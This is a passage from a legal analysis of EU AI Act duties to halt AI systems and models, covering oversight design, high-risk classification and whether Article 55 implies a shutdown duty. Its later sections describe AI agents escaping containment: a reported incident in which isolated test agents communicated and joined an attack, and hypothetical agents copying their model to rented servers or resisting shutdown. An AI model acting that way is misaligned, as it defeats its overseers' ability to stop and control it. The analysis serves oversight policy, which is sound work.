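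This evidence concerns the review of finished code, and halting a running system may be easier or harder. The wider evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of those had experts doing tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticises the field for relying mostly on artificial tasks and conceptual argument. The figure of 28 out of 71 therefore can't be assumed to hold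 in a control room, although the MRI study shows that experts are also susceptible to automation bias.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies in which several web and research agents performed better with a person in the loop than alone. The benefit depends on people being able to spot and react to unwanted behaviour.

An overseer may also see the problem and still do nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists authority among the conditions for oversight, meaning that overriding the system "carries no career cost under a throughput metric". A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of files processed has a reason to let the system run. This is a principle of organisational design with much less measurement behind it than automation bias, but it is easy to act on. The deployer can promise in writing that nobody will suffer for a false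 alarm, and can leave stopped time out of performance targets. Making the stop easy to undo should also help, because people will more readily press a button that interrupts work for two minutes than one that interrupts it for a day.

### The time limit

Article 14 sets no time limit, so the builder has to derive one. An invented example shows how. An agent cleaning up a customer database goes wrong and takes 30 unwanted actions a minute. The overseer notices after 2 minutes, and the halt takes 10 seconds. The agent takes 60 unwanted actions before the overseer notices and 5 more during the halt, for a total of 65. If a fifth of them are irreversible, the company cannot undo 13.

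In general:

irreversible actions = actions per minute × irreversible share × (minutes to notice + minutes to halt)

| Change to the example | Actions done | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 13 |
| The halt takes 1 second | 60 | 12 |
| The overseer notices after 30 seconds | 20 | 4 |
| The agent can take only 6 actions a minute | 13 | about 3 |
| Deleted records go to a recycle bin, so only one action in twenty is irreversible | 65 | about 3 |
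| A person must approve each irreversible action | about 32 | about 3 |

A faster halt barely helps, because nearly all the damage happens before anyone presses the button. Spending on detection helps far more here. If each of *CURA*'s steps counts as one action, its median warning of 31 steps would amount to about a minute at this agent's pace.

Slowing the agent down helps only if the overseer notices a problem after a certain amount of time, rather than after a certain number of changes. If the overseer notices only after 60 strange changes, the slower agent will still make all 60, but over ten minutes. Slowing the agent also delays its work every day, even when nothing goes wrong, while a recycle bin doesn't.

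The row on approval uses figures from Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. The 34 people who had to approve every action took about 8 seconds per action and approved 96 of the 238 requests that exceeded the task, or 40%. In the invented example, each round of five actions therefore takes 10 seconds of work and 8 seconds of waiting for approval. The agent completes about seven rounds before the halt, and the overseer wrongly approves about three of the seven irreversible actions.

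That may be too pessimistic, since someone who refuses a strange request has noticed the problem and can press stop at once. It may also be too optimistic, because people can stop paying close attention when they face one prompt after another, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as "approval fatigue". Asking about all 30 actions would take four minutes for each minute of the agent's work and tire the overseer with questions about harmless changes, so it is better to save the prompts for irreversible actions.

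Some actions should be blocked in advance instead of prompting a person for approval. Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 excessive requests that reached them. This approval rate can't be compared directly with the first group's, because people who had chosen "never" saw no such prompts. But the "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive requests they covered, without anyone having to pay attention at the time. If the database agent does not need to delete customers permanently, the provider should remove that ability.

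The same formula can show how quickly the overseer must notice a problem. This agent takes six irreversible actions a minute, so a company that can tolerate two has 20 seconds to stop it. The halt takes 10 seconds, which leaves the overseer 10 seconds to notice the problem. That is unrealistic for someone watching a screen all afternoon, so the company needs an automatic stop, a slower agent, approval steps or fewer irreversible actions.

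### Work left half done

Even a quick stop can cause problems by leaving a task half done. If the overseer halts the database agent while it is moving customer records from an old system to a new one, some records may end up in both systems and a few in neither. The company may then be worse off than if the agent had finished or never started.

When a stop leaves work unfinished, the company can undo it, complete it or hand it to a person. Undoing it works best when every step can be exactly reversed. Completing it may be right for a payment that has left one account and not reached the other. Handing it to a person is slow, but it is the only choice when an email has gone out and someone has to apologise for it. The builder should choose among these options in advance for each type of action, because the overseer can't be expected to work it out just after pressing the button.

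*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends reducing the problem beforehand by having agents prefer drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution. An agent that prepares 200 changes and applies them together after a check can stop at almost any moment without leaving anything half done. This delays the work, and if the check misses a bad batch, all the damage happens at once. The paper also advises builders to assign an explicit form of oversight to each kind of risky action, including payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, rather than one form for all of them.

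The activity itself must go on while the system is stopped. The bank needs staff who can assess urgent loans by hand and have done so recently enough to remember how. Someone must also have the authority to restart the system. Machine builders require a reset to the initial state after a category 0 stop, and a similar rule suits software. Releasing the button should not by itself restart the agent with the same queue of tasks.

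### Testing and records

AESIA suggests building a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether people catch them. For the insulin pump in its guide, the mode proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. The provider builds the mode and the deployer uses it, both before release and for training. AESIA would confine it to test environments, since someone could act on a planted error in live use. That restriction is sensible for insulin, but it has a drawback, because people who know they are in a test probably watch more closely than usual.

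Forced errors test whether the overseer notices a problem, but the halt needs a separate drill, with the system under full load and an action in progress. The testers should record how long the overseer took to press the button, how long the system took to stop, how many actions went through and what was left unfinished. Those numbers should then replace the builder's guesses in the formula. The testers should also try the stop from wherever overseers work, and check afterwards that nothing the agent started is still running. A new version of the model can change the agent's pace and its typical mistakes, so each new version needs another drill.

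Feedback seems worth giving. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the increase.

The paperwork is modest by comparison. AESIA expects the provider to supply manuals on interrupting the system, and the deployer to record how much autonomy it gives the system and the procedure for overseeing it at that level. The log should contain the action the system proposed or took and the one the responsible person finally chose. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a checklist for hiring tools with similar questions, such as how the design allows a timely override after an alert and how the system logs it. CEN has a separate draft European standard for logging, *AI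 trustworthiness framework*, which has been out for comment since 28 May 2026.

For each real stop, the deployer should log who pressed the button, why, what state the system reached and who restarted it. It should log false alarms just as carefully, because a year in which nobody presses the button may mean either that the system works well or that people are afraid to press it.

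## Deciding whether a product built on a general-purpose model needs a stop function

All this design, testing and logging is compulsory only for high-risk AI systems. A company can find out whether its product needs a stop function by working through five questions in order:

1. Is the product an AI system or only a model? Article 14 does not cover a bare model.
2. Is its intended purpose on the list in Annex III, or is it a product or safety component under the laws in Annex I? If neither, it needs no stop function.
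3. If it is on the Annex III list, does an exception in Article 6(3) take it off again?
4. Who is the provider? That company must supply the stop function.
5. Has another company since turned the product to a high-risk purpose? If so, that company has become the provider and must supply the stop function instead.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed guidance on the second and third questions. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Before relying on a detail, a builder should check whether a final version has replaced the draft.

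### What the product is for

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends for it, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider has to assess this purpose before putting the product on the market. A tool sold for ranking job applicants is therefore high-risk even if no customer has used it for that yet.

Under the European Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants is still high-risk if a recruiter approves every ranking, because its purpose is the same. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it made a system exempt.

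The Annex I route, for regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, applies only if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus narrowed this route. Under its recitals, AI that only assists users or adds convenience is not a safety component. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety is still a safety component. A language model that tells lift passengers which floor the dentist is on would need no stop function under this route, but an AI system that decides whether the doors can safely close probably would.

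Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list, but has no effect on the Annex I route. A system qualifies if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like a person's performance at work, and ranking applicants by suitability will nearly always count.

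The European Commission's hiring examples show how fine the distinctions can be.

| What the system does | Status in the draft | Stop function required? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants, with a recruiter free to overrule it | High-risk | Yes |
| Searches professional networks and draws up a shortlist | High-risk | Yes |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt | No |
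| Writes a job description and chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk | Yes |
| Arranges interview times | Exempt | No |
| Helps applicants tailor their own CVs to a vacancy | Not on the list | No |

A tool that helps applicants tailor their CVs and a tool that ranks applicants for an employer both compare CVs with a job description, and both could run on the same model. Applicants use the first tool's advice themselves and can ignore it, but the employer uses the ranking, and an applicant ranked last may never get an interview.

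Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must write down their reasons before the product goes on the market, and they must register the product in an EU database. The Omnibus simplified registration but still requires it. An authority can fine a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified a system to get around the high-risk rules.

### Assistants sold for everything

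A chat assistant has no single purpose, so whether it is high-risk depends largely on how its provider presents it. Under the European Commission's draft, if the provider presents an assistant as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of its intended purpose and the assistant is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a manager using the assistant to sort CVs.

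The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that this in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and that the presumption may be hard to rebut. Many providers mention human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing, all of which relate to areas listed in Annex III.

The Commission's position is strong when a provider advertises its assistant for hiring, but weaker when the provider's materials never mention hiring. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider *specifies*, and "useful for many tasks" hardly specifies recruitment. Article 25 also refers to general-purpose systems that have not been classified as high-risk, so the legislators evidently expected some to exist. The Commission could answer that such systems would still exist under its approach, as long as their providers had excluded high-risk uses everywhere. That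 reading is possible, but the definition does not clearly require providers to exclude those uses.

Until a court settles the point, a provider that wants to stay outside Article 14 should exclude high-risk uses in its sales material as well as in its terms. Providers that still want to advertise to recruiters should build the stop function.

### Agents

An agent with a browser and an email account can screen job applicants or book flights. Neither annex lists agents as a category, so whether an agent is high-risk depends only on its purpose.

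A vendor might try to avoid the rules by splitting a hiring agent into four modules that separately organise CVs in a database, score applicants, arrange interviews and send acknowledgement emails. Every module except the scorer could be exempt on its own. Under the European Commission's draft, the four together count as a single high-risk system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individual applicants. The stop function should then presumably halt all four, although the draft deals only with classification. A calendar tool that is genuinely separate from the agent, and that the employer runs independently, can stay outside that system.

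The draft is inconsistent about how far this principle goes. In one paragraph, it covers linked agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Under a later paragraph, systems that are part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems" do not qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, but that paragraph does not repeat the condition about purpose.

Suppose two agents only arrange interviews, one by reading calendars and the other by writing to applicants. On the narrower version they are exempt, like the scheduling tool in the Commission's examples. On the broader version they would need a stop function merely because they are linked agents. The narrower version is more convincing, because the risk to an applicant doesn't depend on how many programs arrange the interview. The later paragraph also seems meant to refer to the earlier one, although it cites the wrong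 paragraph number.

There is a larger disagreement over agents sold for any kind of office work. The Commission's approach to broadly marketed systems gives particular weight to high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do, so the more an agent can do, the more likely it is to count as high-risk. On a stricter reading of "intended purpose", an agent's abilities don't matter until its provider or a customer assigns it a listed task. The Commission's approach protects people better when a provider knows what customers will do with an agent, but the stricter reading makes it easier to know in advance which rules apply.

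The Act's Advisory Forum, which includes commercial and non-commercial members, may give further advice on agents. On 16 November it discussed them as a possible subject for its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Five products

The table applies the five questions to products that could all run on the same model. It assumes that the model's developer also makes the chat assistant.

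| Product | High-risk? | Who must supply the stop function? | What does it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare model sold through an API, a connection for other companies' software | No, because it is not a system | Nobody | Nothing |
| A chat assistant whose terms exclude high-risk uses | No, if all its other materials exclude them too | Nobody (the developer, if the exclusion fails) | If required, the assistant's work for that customer |
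| The same assistant, when an employer uses it to rank applicants | Yes | Usually the employer | The ranking and anything it sets off |
| A vendor's hiring agent built on the API | Yes | The vendor | The agent |
| The model developer's own hiring product | Yes | The developer | The hiring product |

**The bare model.** The Act's scope clause lists providers of AI systems separately from providers of general-purpose models, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It can be hard to tell whether a developer is selling only a model. If a customer can send a task through the API and the developer's servers search the web, run code and return the finished work, the developer is supplying something close to an agent. Even if that counts as an AI system, it is high-risk only if it has a high-risk purpose.

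**The chat assistant.** If the exclusion of high-risk uses fails, the developer must give the people who oversee the assistant at each customer a way to stop it. Many chat assistants have a button that halts an answer, which might be enough for an assistant that only writes text. An assistant that can schedule tasks or send emails needs a stop function that also halts those actions.

Suppose the supermarket chain's HR department writes a standing instruction for the assistant to rank every applicant. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, a company becomes the provider of a system not classified as high-risk if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) confirms that this can happen to an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or creates an agent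 to sift CVs. The supermarket would then need its own stop procedure, which could be as simple as ending the session and holding back any messages to applicants. It would also take on a provider's other duties, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which are far more work.

It is less clear whether a single store manager who pastes five CVs into the assistant has changed its purpose or simply misused it. The Act has a separate concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission describes as use outside the intended purpose. A company-wide instruction looks much more like a change of purpose than a single lapse does. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should help to distinguish the two.

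The supermarket's position also depends on how the developer marketed the assistant. If broad marketing had already made the assistant high-risk, the supermarket would not have changed its status. The supermarket would be only a deployer, and the developer would owe it a stop function. The word "classified" makes it unclear who owes the stop function if the developer wrongly judged its assistant not to be high-risk. The supermarket could argue that the assistant was legally high-risk all along, while the developer could point to its own classification. The supermarket's argument seems better, because otherwise a developer could pass its duties to customers by making a mistake.

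The roles are the same as for the CV tool. The software company that sells the agent is the provider from the start, and the supermarket is the deployer. The model's developer does not become the agent's provider merely by supplying the model.

When the developer provides its own hiring product, it controls both the product and the model, so it could stop either. Article 14 still requires only that overseers can interrupt the high-risk system, which is the hiring product. The developer must give the supermarket a way to halt that product, but can leave the model running for its API customers.

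### Whether the stop function ever reaches the model

No one has to be able to shut down the model for all its users in any of the five cases. This follows both from the word "system" and from who holds the stop function. The overseers who must be able to use it mostly work for deployers, so if it had to shut down the shared model, a supermarket's HR manager could switch off a hospital's transcription software.

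Shutting down the model would not necessarily meet the requirement. Suppose the vendor's agent has ranked 300 applicants and queued 150 rejection emails. If the model goes offline, the agent can't rank anyone else, but the mail server can still send the rejections, so the system has not come to a halt in a safe state.

In some products, stopping the application also stops a copy of the model. A hospital might run an application on its own server with a model that nothing else uses, and the simplest stop procedure might shut down the application and the model together. The developer's other copies of the model would keep running. A vendor could also halt its product by shutting down a model it hosts for several products, but that would be its own design choice, and a poor one if the other products are working properly.

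A developer's main chat assistant is the strongest candidate for an exception. If broad marketing makes it high-risk, the stop-button requirement applies to the product through which many people use the model. Even then, each customer's overseers only need to be able to stop the assistant's work for that customer.

### What the model's developer owes the vendor

A vendor that builds on someone else's model is responsible for the whole system, including parts it cannot inspect. Article 53(1)(b) therefore requires the model's developer to give downstream providers technical documentation. The European Commission says the developer must also cooperate with downstream providers, for example by supplying information, so that they can meet their own duties under the Act. Recital 85 also calls for close cooperation, but it concerns providers of general-purpose *systems* that other companies use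 in high-risk systems. None of this requires the developer to operate a stop function for the vendor.

Article 25(4) goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, describes the paragraph as a general rule for input suppliers. The Omnibus has since added AI models to the list of things they supply. The paragraph exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of open-source general-purpose models.

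Whether this includes help with stopping depends on how the product works. If the hiring agent runs on the vendor's servers and sends the model one short request at a time, the vendor can stop sending requests and block the agent's tools, so it needs almost nothing from the developer. But if the vendor hands over a whole task ("screen these 2,000 applicants and email the best 50") and the developer's servers run it over several hours, closing the vendor's own program may not stop the task.

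In that arrangement the vendor needs a way to cancel a running task, information about how long cancellation takes and what it leaves unfinished, and access to test it. The vendor cannot comply with Article 14 without these, so they fit the words "capabilities" and "technical access" in Article 25(4), and the agreement should cover them. If the developer does not offer cancellation, the vendor should keep control of the agent's email account or choose another supplier. Even on this generous reading of Article 25(4), the developer only has to help stop one customer's task, not the model.

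A sensible agreement would also cover the case where the developer takes the model offline, which stops the vendor's agent even if the vendor objects. Advance notice would give the vendor time to finish or cancel the agent's tasks. Article 25(4) does not mention notice, but a vendor could argue that it needs notice to keep its system safe.

An employer that turns a chat assistant into a ranking tool is in a weaker position than the vendor. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to help the new one with technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. That duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The employer could therefore take on all the duties of a provider without any right under Article 25(2) to the original provider's help.

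The better reading of Article 25 is that a developer that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't owe help to a customer that goes ahead with one anyway. The supermarket might try to rely on Article 25(4), since the developer has supplied it with an AI system, but if that worked, the exception in Article 25(2) would achieve very little.

The two sets of duties also start at different times. Article 53 already applies to new models. Article 25 is part of the high-risk rules, which apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A vendor that signs a long contract before then should negotiate the cancellation terms now. If the developer breaches the Act, the vendor can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can provide the factual basis for an inquiry.

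### Who enforces the requirement

National authorities will supervise the hiring agent's vendor and the employer that has become a provider, because neither made the underlying model. The AI Office will supervise the developer's own hiring product, because the European Commission's *Article 75* text makes that office exclusively responsible when one company or group made both the model and the system.

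As an exception, national authorities keep responsibility where specialised supervision already exists. This covers AI related to Annex I products, AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A bank that trains its own model and builds a credit-scoring system on it may therefore still answer to a national supervisor. The AI Office is also responsible for AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU's Digital Services Act covers, whoever made the model.

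The AI Office normally supervises the provider but not the deployer. If the developer sells the supermarket a hiring product with no stop function, the AI Office deals with the developer. If the product has a good stop function but the supermarket keeps using it after finding reason to think it discriminates, the national authority deals with the supermarket. The AI Office would supervise both only if the supermarket belonged to the developer's group.

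This division could delay enforcement. A national authority that suspects the developer of breaking the rules must ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to announce whether it will act. In the meantime, the authority can act against the supermarket as deployer, which may be the quickest way to stop a harmful product in a particular workplace. The AI Office must notify a country's authority before withdrawing or recalling the product from that country's market.

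National authorities may also need the AI Office's help with products that remain under their own supervision. An authority investigating the vendor's agent might be unable to tell whether the developer's servers stop working on a task after the vendor cancels it. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get this information and failed, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access to it. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. If customers can use a general-purpose assistant directly for a high-risk purpose, a national authority with sufficient reason to suspect a breach must evaluate the assistant together with the AI Office.

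Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the AI Office's new role to 2 August 2026. The AI Office can therefore supervise a developer's hiring product under the parts of the Act that already apply, such as the bans on certain practices, but not yet under Article 14.

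## What the Act requires of model providers, and whether a shutdown duty can be read into it

Article 14 covers only products, so a duty to be able to shut down a frontier model would have to come from the Act's rules for models in Chapter V. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Neither article mentions stopping, interrupting or shutting down a model. The open question is whether the general wording of Article 55 still requires providers to be able to shut a model down.

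### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 deals largely with documents, and a provider could meet every duty in it without being able to shut its model down. The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires a provider to keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can do and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

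Article 55(1) is more relevant to a shutdown duty. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* prints the provision's four points beside the recitals that explain them.

| Point | What the provider must do | Connection with stopping a model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | Testers could discover that the model resists shutdown |
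| (b) | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, marketing or use | "Mitigate" could include stopping |
| (c) | Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Stopping could be one of the measures reported |
| (d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity | Good security keeps copies where the provider can still stop them |

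Point (c) requires the provider to report possible corrective measures, but not to take them. By contrast, Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A model provider that reported an incident promptly and then did nothing would satisfy point (c), although it would probably breach point (b).

Articles 14, 20 and 26 are all in Chapter III, "High-Risk AI Systems". Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a risky system. Chapter V has no equivalent of any of the three, so it contains no express duty either to be able to stop a model or to stop one.

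In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, reads the Act in much the same way. Perez searched forty AI laws, standards and company policies for provisions on stopping AI, and found that in the EU's rules, only Article 14 and the voluntary Code of Practice treat the ability to stop as something to design in. Perez also proposes a new legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop AI agents, which would be partly redundant if Article 55 already contained one. However, a general duty to mitigate risk could require a stop without mentioning stopping, so the search may have missed it.

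The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but changed only one paragraph of Chapter V, on how the Commission monitors codes of practice. This is only weak evidence that legislators rejected a shutdown duty, because the Council decided on the text on 29 June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July.

### The case for an implied duty

Nobody appears to have argued in print that Article 55 contains a shutdown duty, so the argument has to be put together from its parts:

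1. A provider must mitigate systemic risks.
2. Losing control of a model is a systemic risk.
3. A provider that is losing control of a model can limit the harm only if it can stop the model.
4. A provider that cannot stop its model therefore cannot mitigate the risk, and breaches Article 55(1)(b).

Step 1 comes directly from the article, but the Act does not define "mitigate". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should implement their duties. That vagueness helps the argument here, because "mitigate" can then include stopping a model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a biology model, describes restricting who can access a model as a typical mitigation under Article 55, and cutting off everyone is the extreme form of that restriction. Recital 114 calls for appropriate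 measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", so mitigation continues after the model is released.

Step 2 is hard to dispute. *Recital 110* of the Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention, along with models that copy themselves or train other models. It also says that a model's autonomy and access to tools influence systemic risk. The European Commission expects providers to address loss of control, which the Code of Practice defines partly as losing the ability to shut a model down.

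The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose a developer's agents start copying the model they run on to rented servers. Filtering the model's answers will do little to stop this, and better training for the next version will come too late. If the developer can halt every copy it still controls, those copies at least cannot make further copies.

The purpose of the Act supports this argument. EU courts interpret a provision by its wording, its context and the aims of the law it belongs to. The Omnibus's first recital describes the Act as ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. That aim is hard to reconcile with letting a company supply a very capable model that it has no way to stop. But the same recital also lists support for innovation among the Act's aims, and a provider would certainly cite that in response.

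The *Amazon* judgment on the Digital Services Act, which also requires very large companies to manage systemic risks, is a partial precedent. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, the court accepted that the duties of very large online platforms interfere with their freedom to conduct a business and may require costly and complex technical solutions, but upheld the duties anyway. EU Law Analysis reads this as support for a flexible approach to proportionality in laws that try to prevent systemic harm before it happens. A provider would therefore struggle to defeat a shutdown duty by objecting to its cost. But the legislature had written the duties in *Amazon* into the law, so the court did not have to infer them.

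The best argument for an implied shutdown duty probably concerns models that are not yet on the market. The Act generally does not regulate research and development, but Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks that stem from *developing* a model, and the European Commission has cited this wording as an example of a duty that applies before release. At that stage, a provider has no customers to cut off and no product to withdraw. If agents escape from a test, someone inside the company has to halt them, and a duty to "mitigate" that risk would mean little if it never included the ability to do so.

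### The case against

The legislators wrote into Article 14 a requirement for a stop function that halts the system in a safe state, but they put nothing like it in Article 55. The usual inference is that they left it out on purpose.

That inference is weaker here than it would be within a single chapter, because Chapter III sets detailed requirements for products, while Article 55 sets broad goals and leaves the detail to codes and standards. Article 55 also does not mention usage limits or training a model to refuse dangerous requests, yet nobody concludes that these fall outside "mitigate". An opponent could answer that Article 55 does name adversarial testing and cybersecurity, so the legislators named specific measures when they cared enough about them. On balance, the omission counts against a separate shutdown duty, but it does not show that stopping a model can never be a necessary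 mitigation.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a more serious problem for the implied duty. Article 55 applies to them if they have systemic risk. The European Commission accepts that risks may be harder to mitigate once the weights are released, and concludes that providers may need to assess and mitigate them beforehand. If Article 55 required a provider to be able to stop every copy, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a model with systemic risk. The legislators would surely have stated such a ban explicitly. An implied duty could at most cover the copies that the developer still controls.

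The possible fine also matters because EU law requires a penalty to have a clear and unambiguous legal basis, so that companies can know in advance what conduct is punishable. A provider cannot tell from the word "mitigate" how quickly a shutdown must work, who must be able to start it, or whether it must cover customised versions and copies on a cloud company's machines. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent, from the model itself down to the power supply, and different companies usually control them. A court that found a shutdown duty in Article 55 would have to decide which of these places the duty covered.

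This is a strong argument against fining a provider for lacking a particular kind of switch, but a much weaker one against fining it for failing to mitigate a serious risk by any adequate means. The Commission has long fined companies for "abuse" of a dominant position, a similarly imprecise term.

Article 55 also lets the provider choose its mitigations, at least initially. Palumbo objects to this in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, arguing that under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, private companies exercise political discretion when they assess and mitigate systemic risks, with the Commission as their only supervisor. The Commission's standard for providers that do not follow the Code is that their measures should be "adequate, effective, and proportionate", which they can achieve with different tools.

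Developers have relied on other tools. Perez reports that OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities provides for containing a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) by isolating its software environment and limiting its permissions, so that it lacks the means to do harm. None of the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commits the developer to building in a way to interrupt the model.

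The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. It began in an internal OpenAI test, and containment failed badly. Later investigations, which Perez summarises, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. But a shutdown capability might not have helped much. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. A provider that spent its whole safety budget on a shutdown switch and nothing on detection would therefore have mitigated very little.

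A sudden shutdown can also do harm. Recital 110 counts disruption of critical sectors among the systemic risks, and switching off a model that hospitals and banks depend on could cause such disruption. This is more a reason to use a shutdown capability carefully and plan for its consequences than a reason not to have one.

The last objection is that the Act already addresses dangerous models by letting the Commission request their restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93. The legislators may have preferred to deal with such models case by case. A supporter of the implied duty could reply that this power is of little use if the provider can't carry out the request, and that Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate when the Commission uses its powers.

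That reply is weaker than it seems, because a company that sells access to a model on its own servers can usually stop selling it without special preparation. In June 2026 a US government order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. But a provider that can withdraw a model from its customers may still be unable to halt every copy running inside the company. The power to request a withdrawal therefore implies, at most, that a provider must be able to stop supplying its model.

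### A duty that depends on the risk

Perez finds a similar problem in Korea's Framework Act on AI, which requires operators to respond to safety accidents and providers of high-impact AI to assign people to oversee it. Perez observes that both tasks presuppose an ability to stop the system, but that the Korean law does not require one. The same distinction between what a duty presupposes and what the law requires helps in interpreting Article 55.

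Article 55 seems to require a shutdown capability only when nothing else would adequately reduce a particular systemic risk. It contains no separate duty to have the capability, so lacking it would not in itself be a breach. But a provider must mitigate its systemic risks, and one that fails to do so is unlikely to be excused because it had no way to shut the model down.

On this reading, which is inferred from the text and has not been officially confirmed, whether a provider has a shutdown duty depends on the model. If the model only answers questions, has no access to tools and runs on the developer's own servers, its provider may need little more than the ordinary ability to take a service offline. A different model might run thousands of agents for days at a time, some of them with access to the developer's own code and computers. If containment fails there, the ordinary measures for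 closing customer accounts will not stop the agents, and the provider would find it hard to defend having no tested way to halt them.

The main factual dispute would be whether containment and monitoring are adequate on their own. A provider could cite years without an escape, and the AI Office could respond with the events of July 2026. A provider will also have more trouble showing that its measures are adequate once several competitors have an automated shutdown capability, which OpenAI has told members of Congress it is building. As models become more autonomous, the conditional duty comes closer to being a general one, even if nobody amends the Act.

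### What the courts and the Commission have left open

No EU court appears to have ruled on whether Article 55 requires a shutdown capability. Courts have had little opportunity to do so, since enforcement began only in August 2026.

The Commission's published guidance doesn't settle the matter either. According to the law firm Freshfields, its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models mainly cover what counts as such a model, when a provider places one on the market, the exemptions for open-source models, and enforcement. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk assessment and mitigation among the duties for the most capable models but doesn't give shutdown as an example. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Omnibus extended that mandate to the duties of deployers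 but did not add Article 55.

While experts were still drafting the Code, the European Commission said an important question was which safety measures belong in the model and which belong in the system around it. If the Commission concluded that measures in the system, such as cutting off an agent's tools, were enough for most risks, the case for an implied shutdown duty on model providers would be much weaker.

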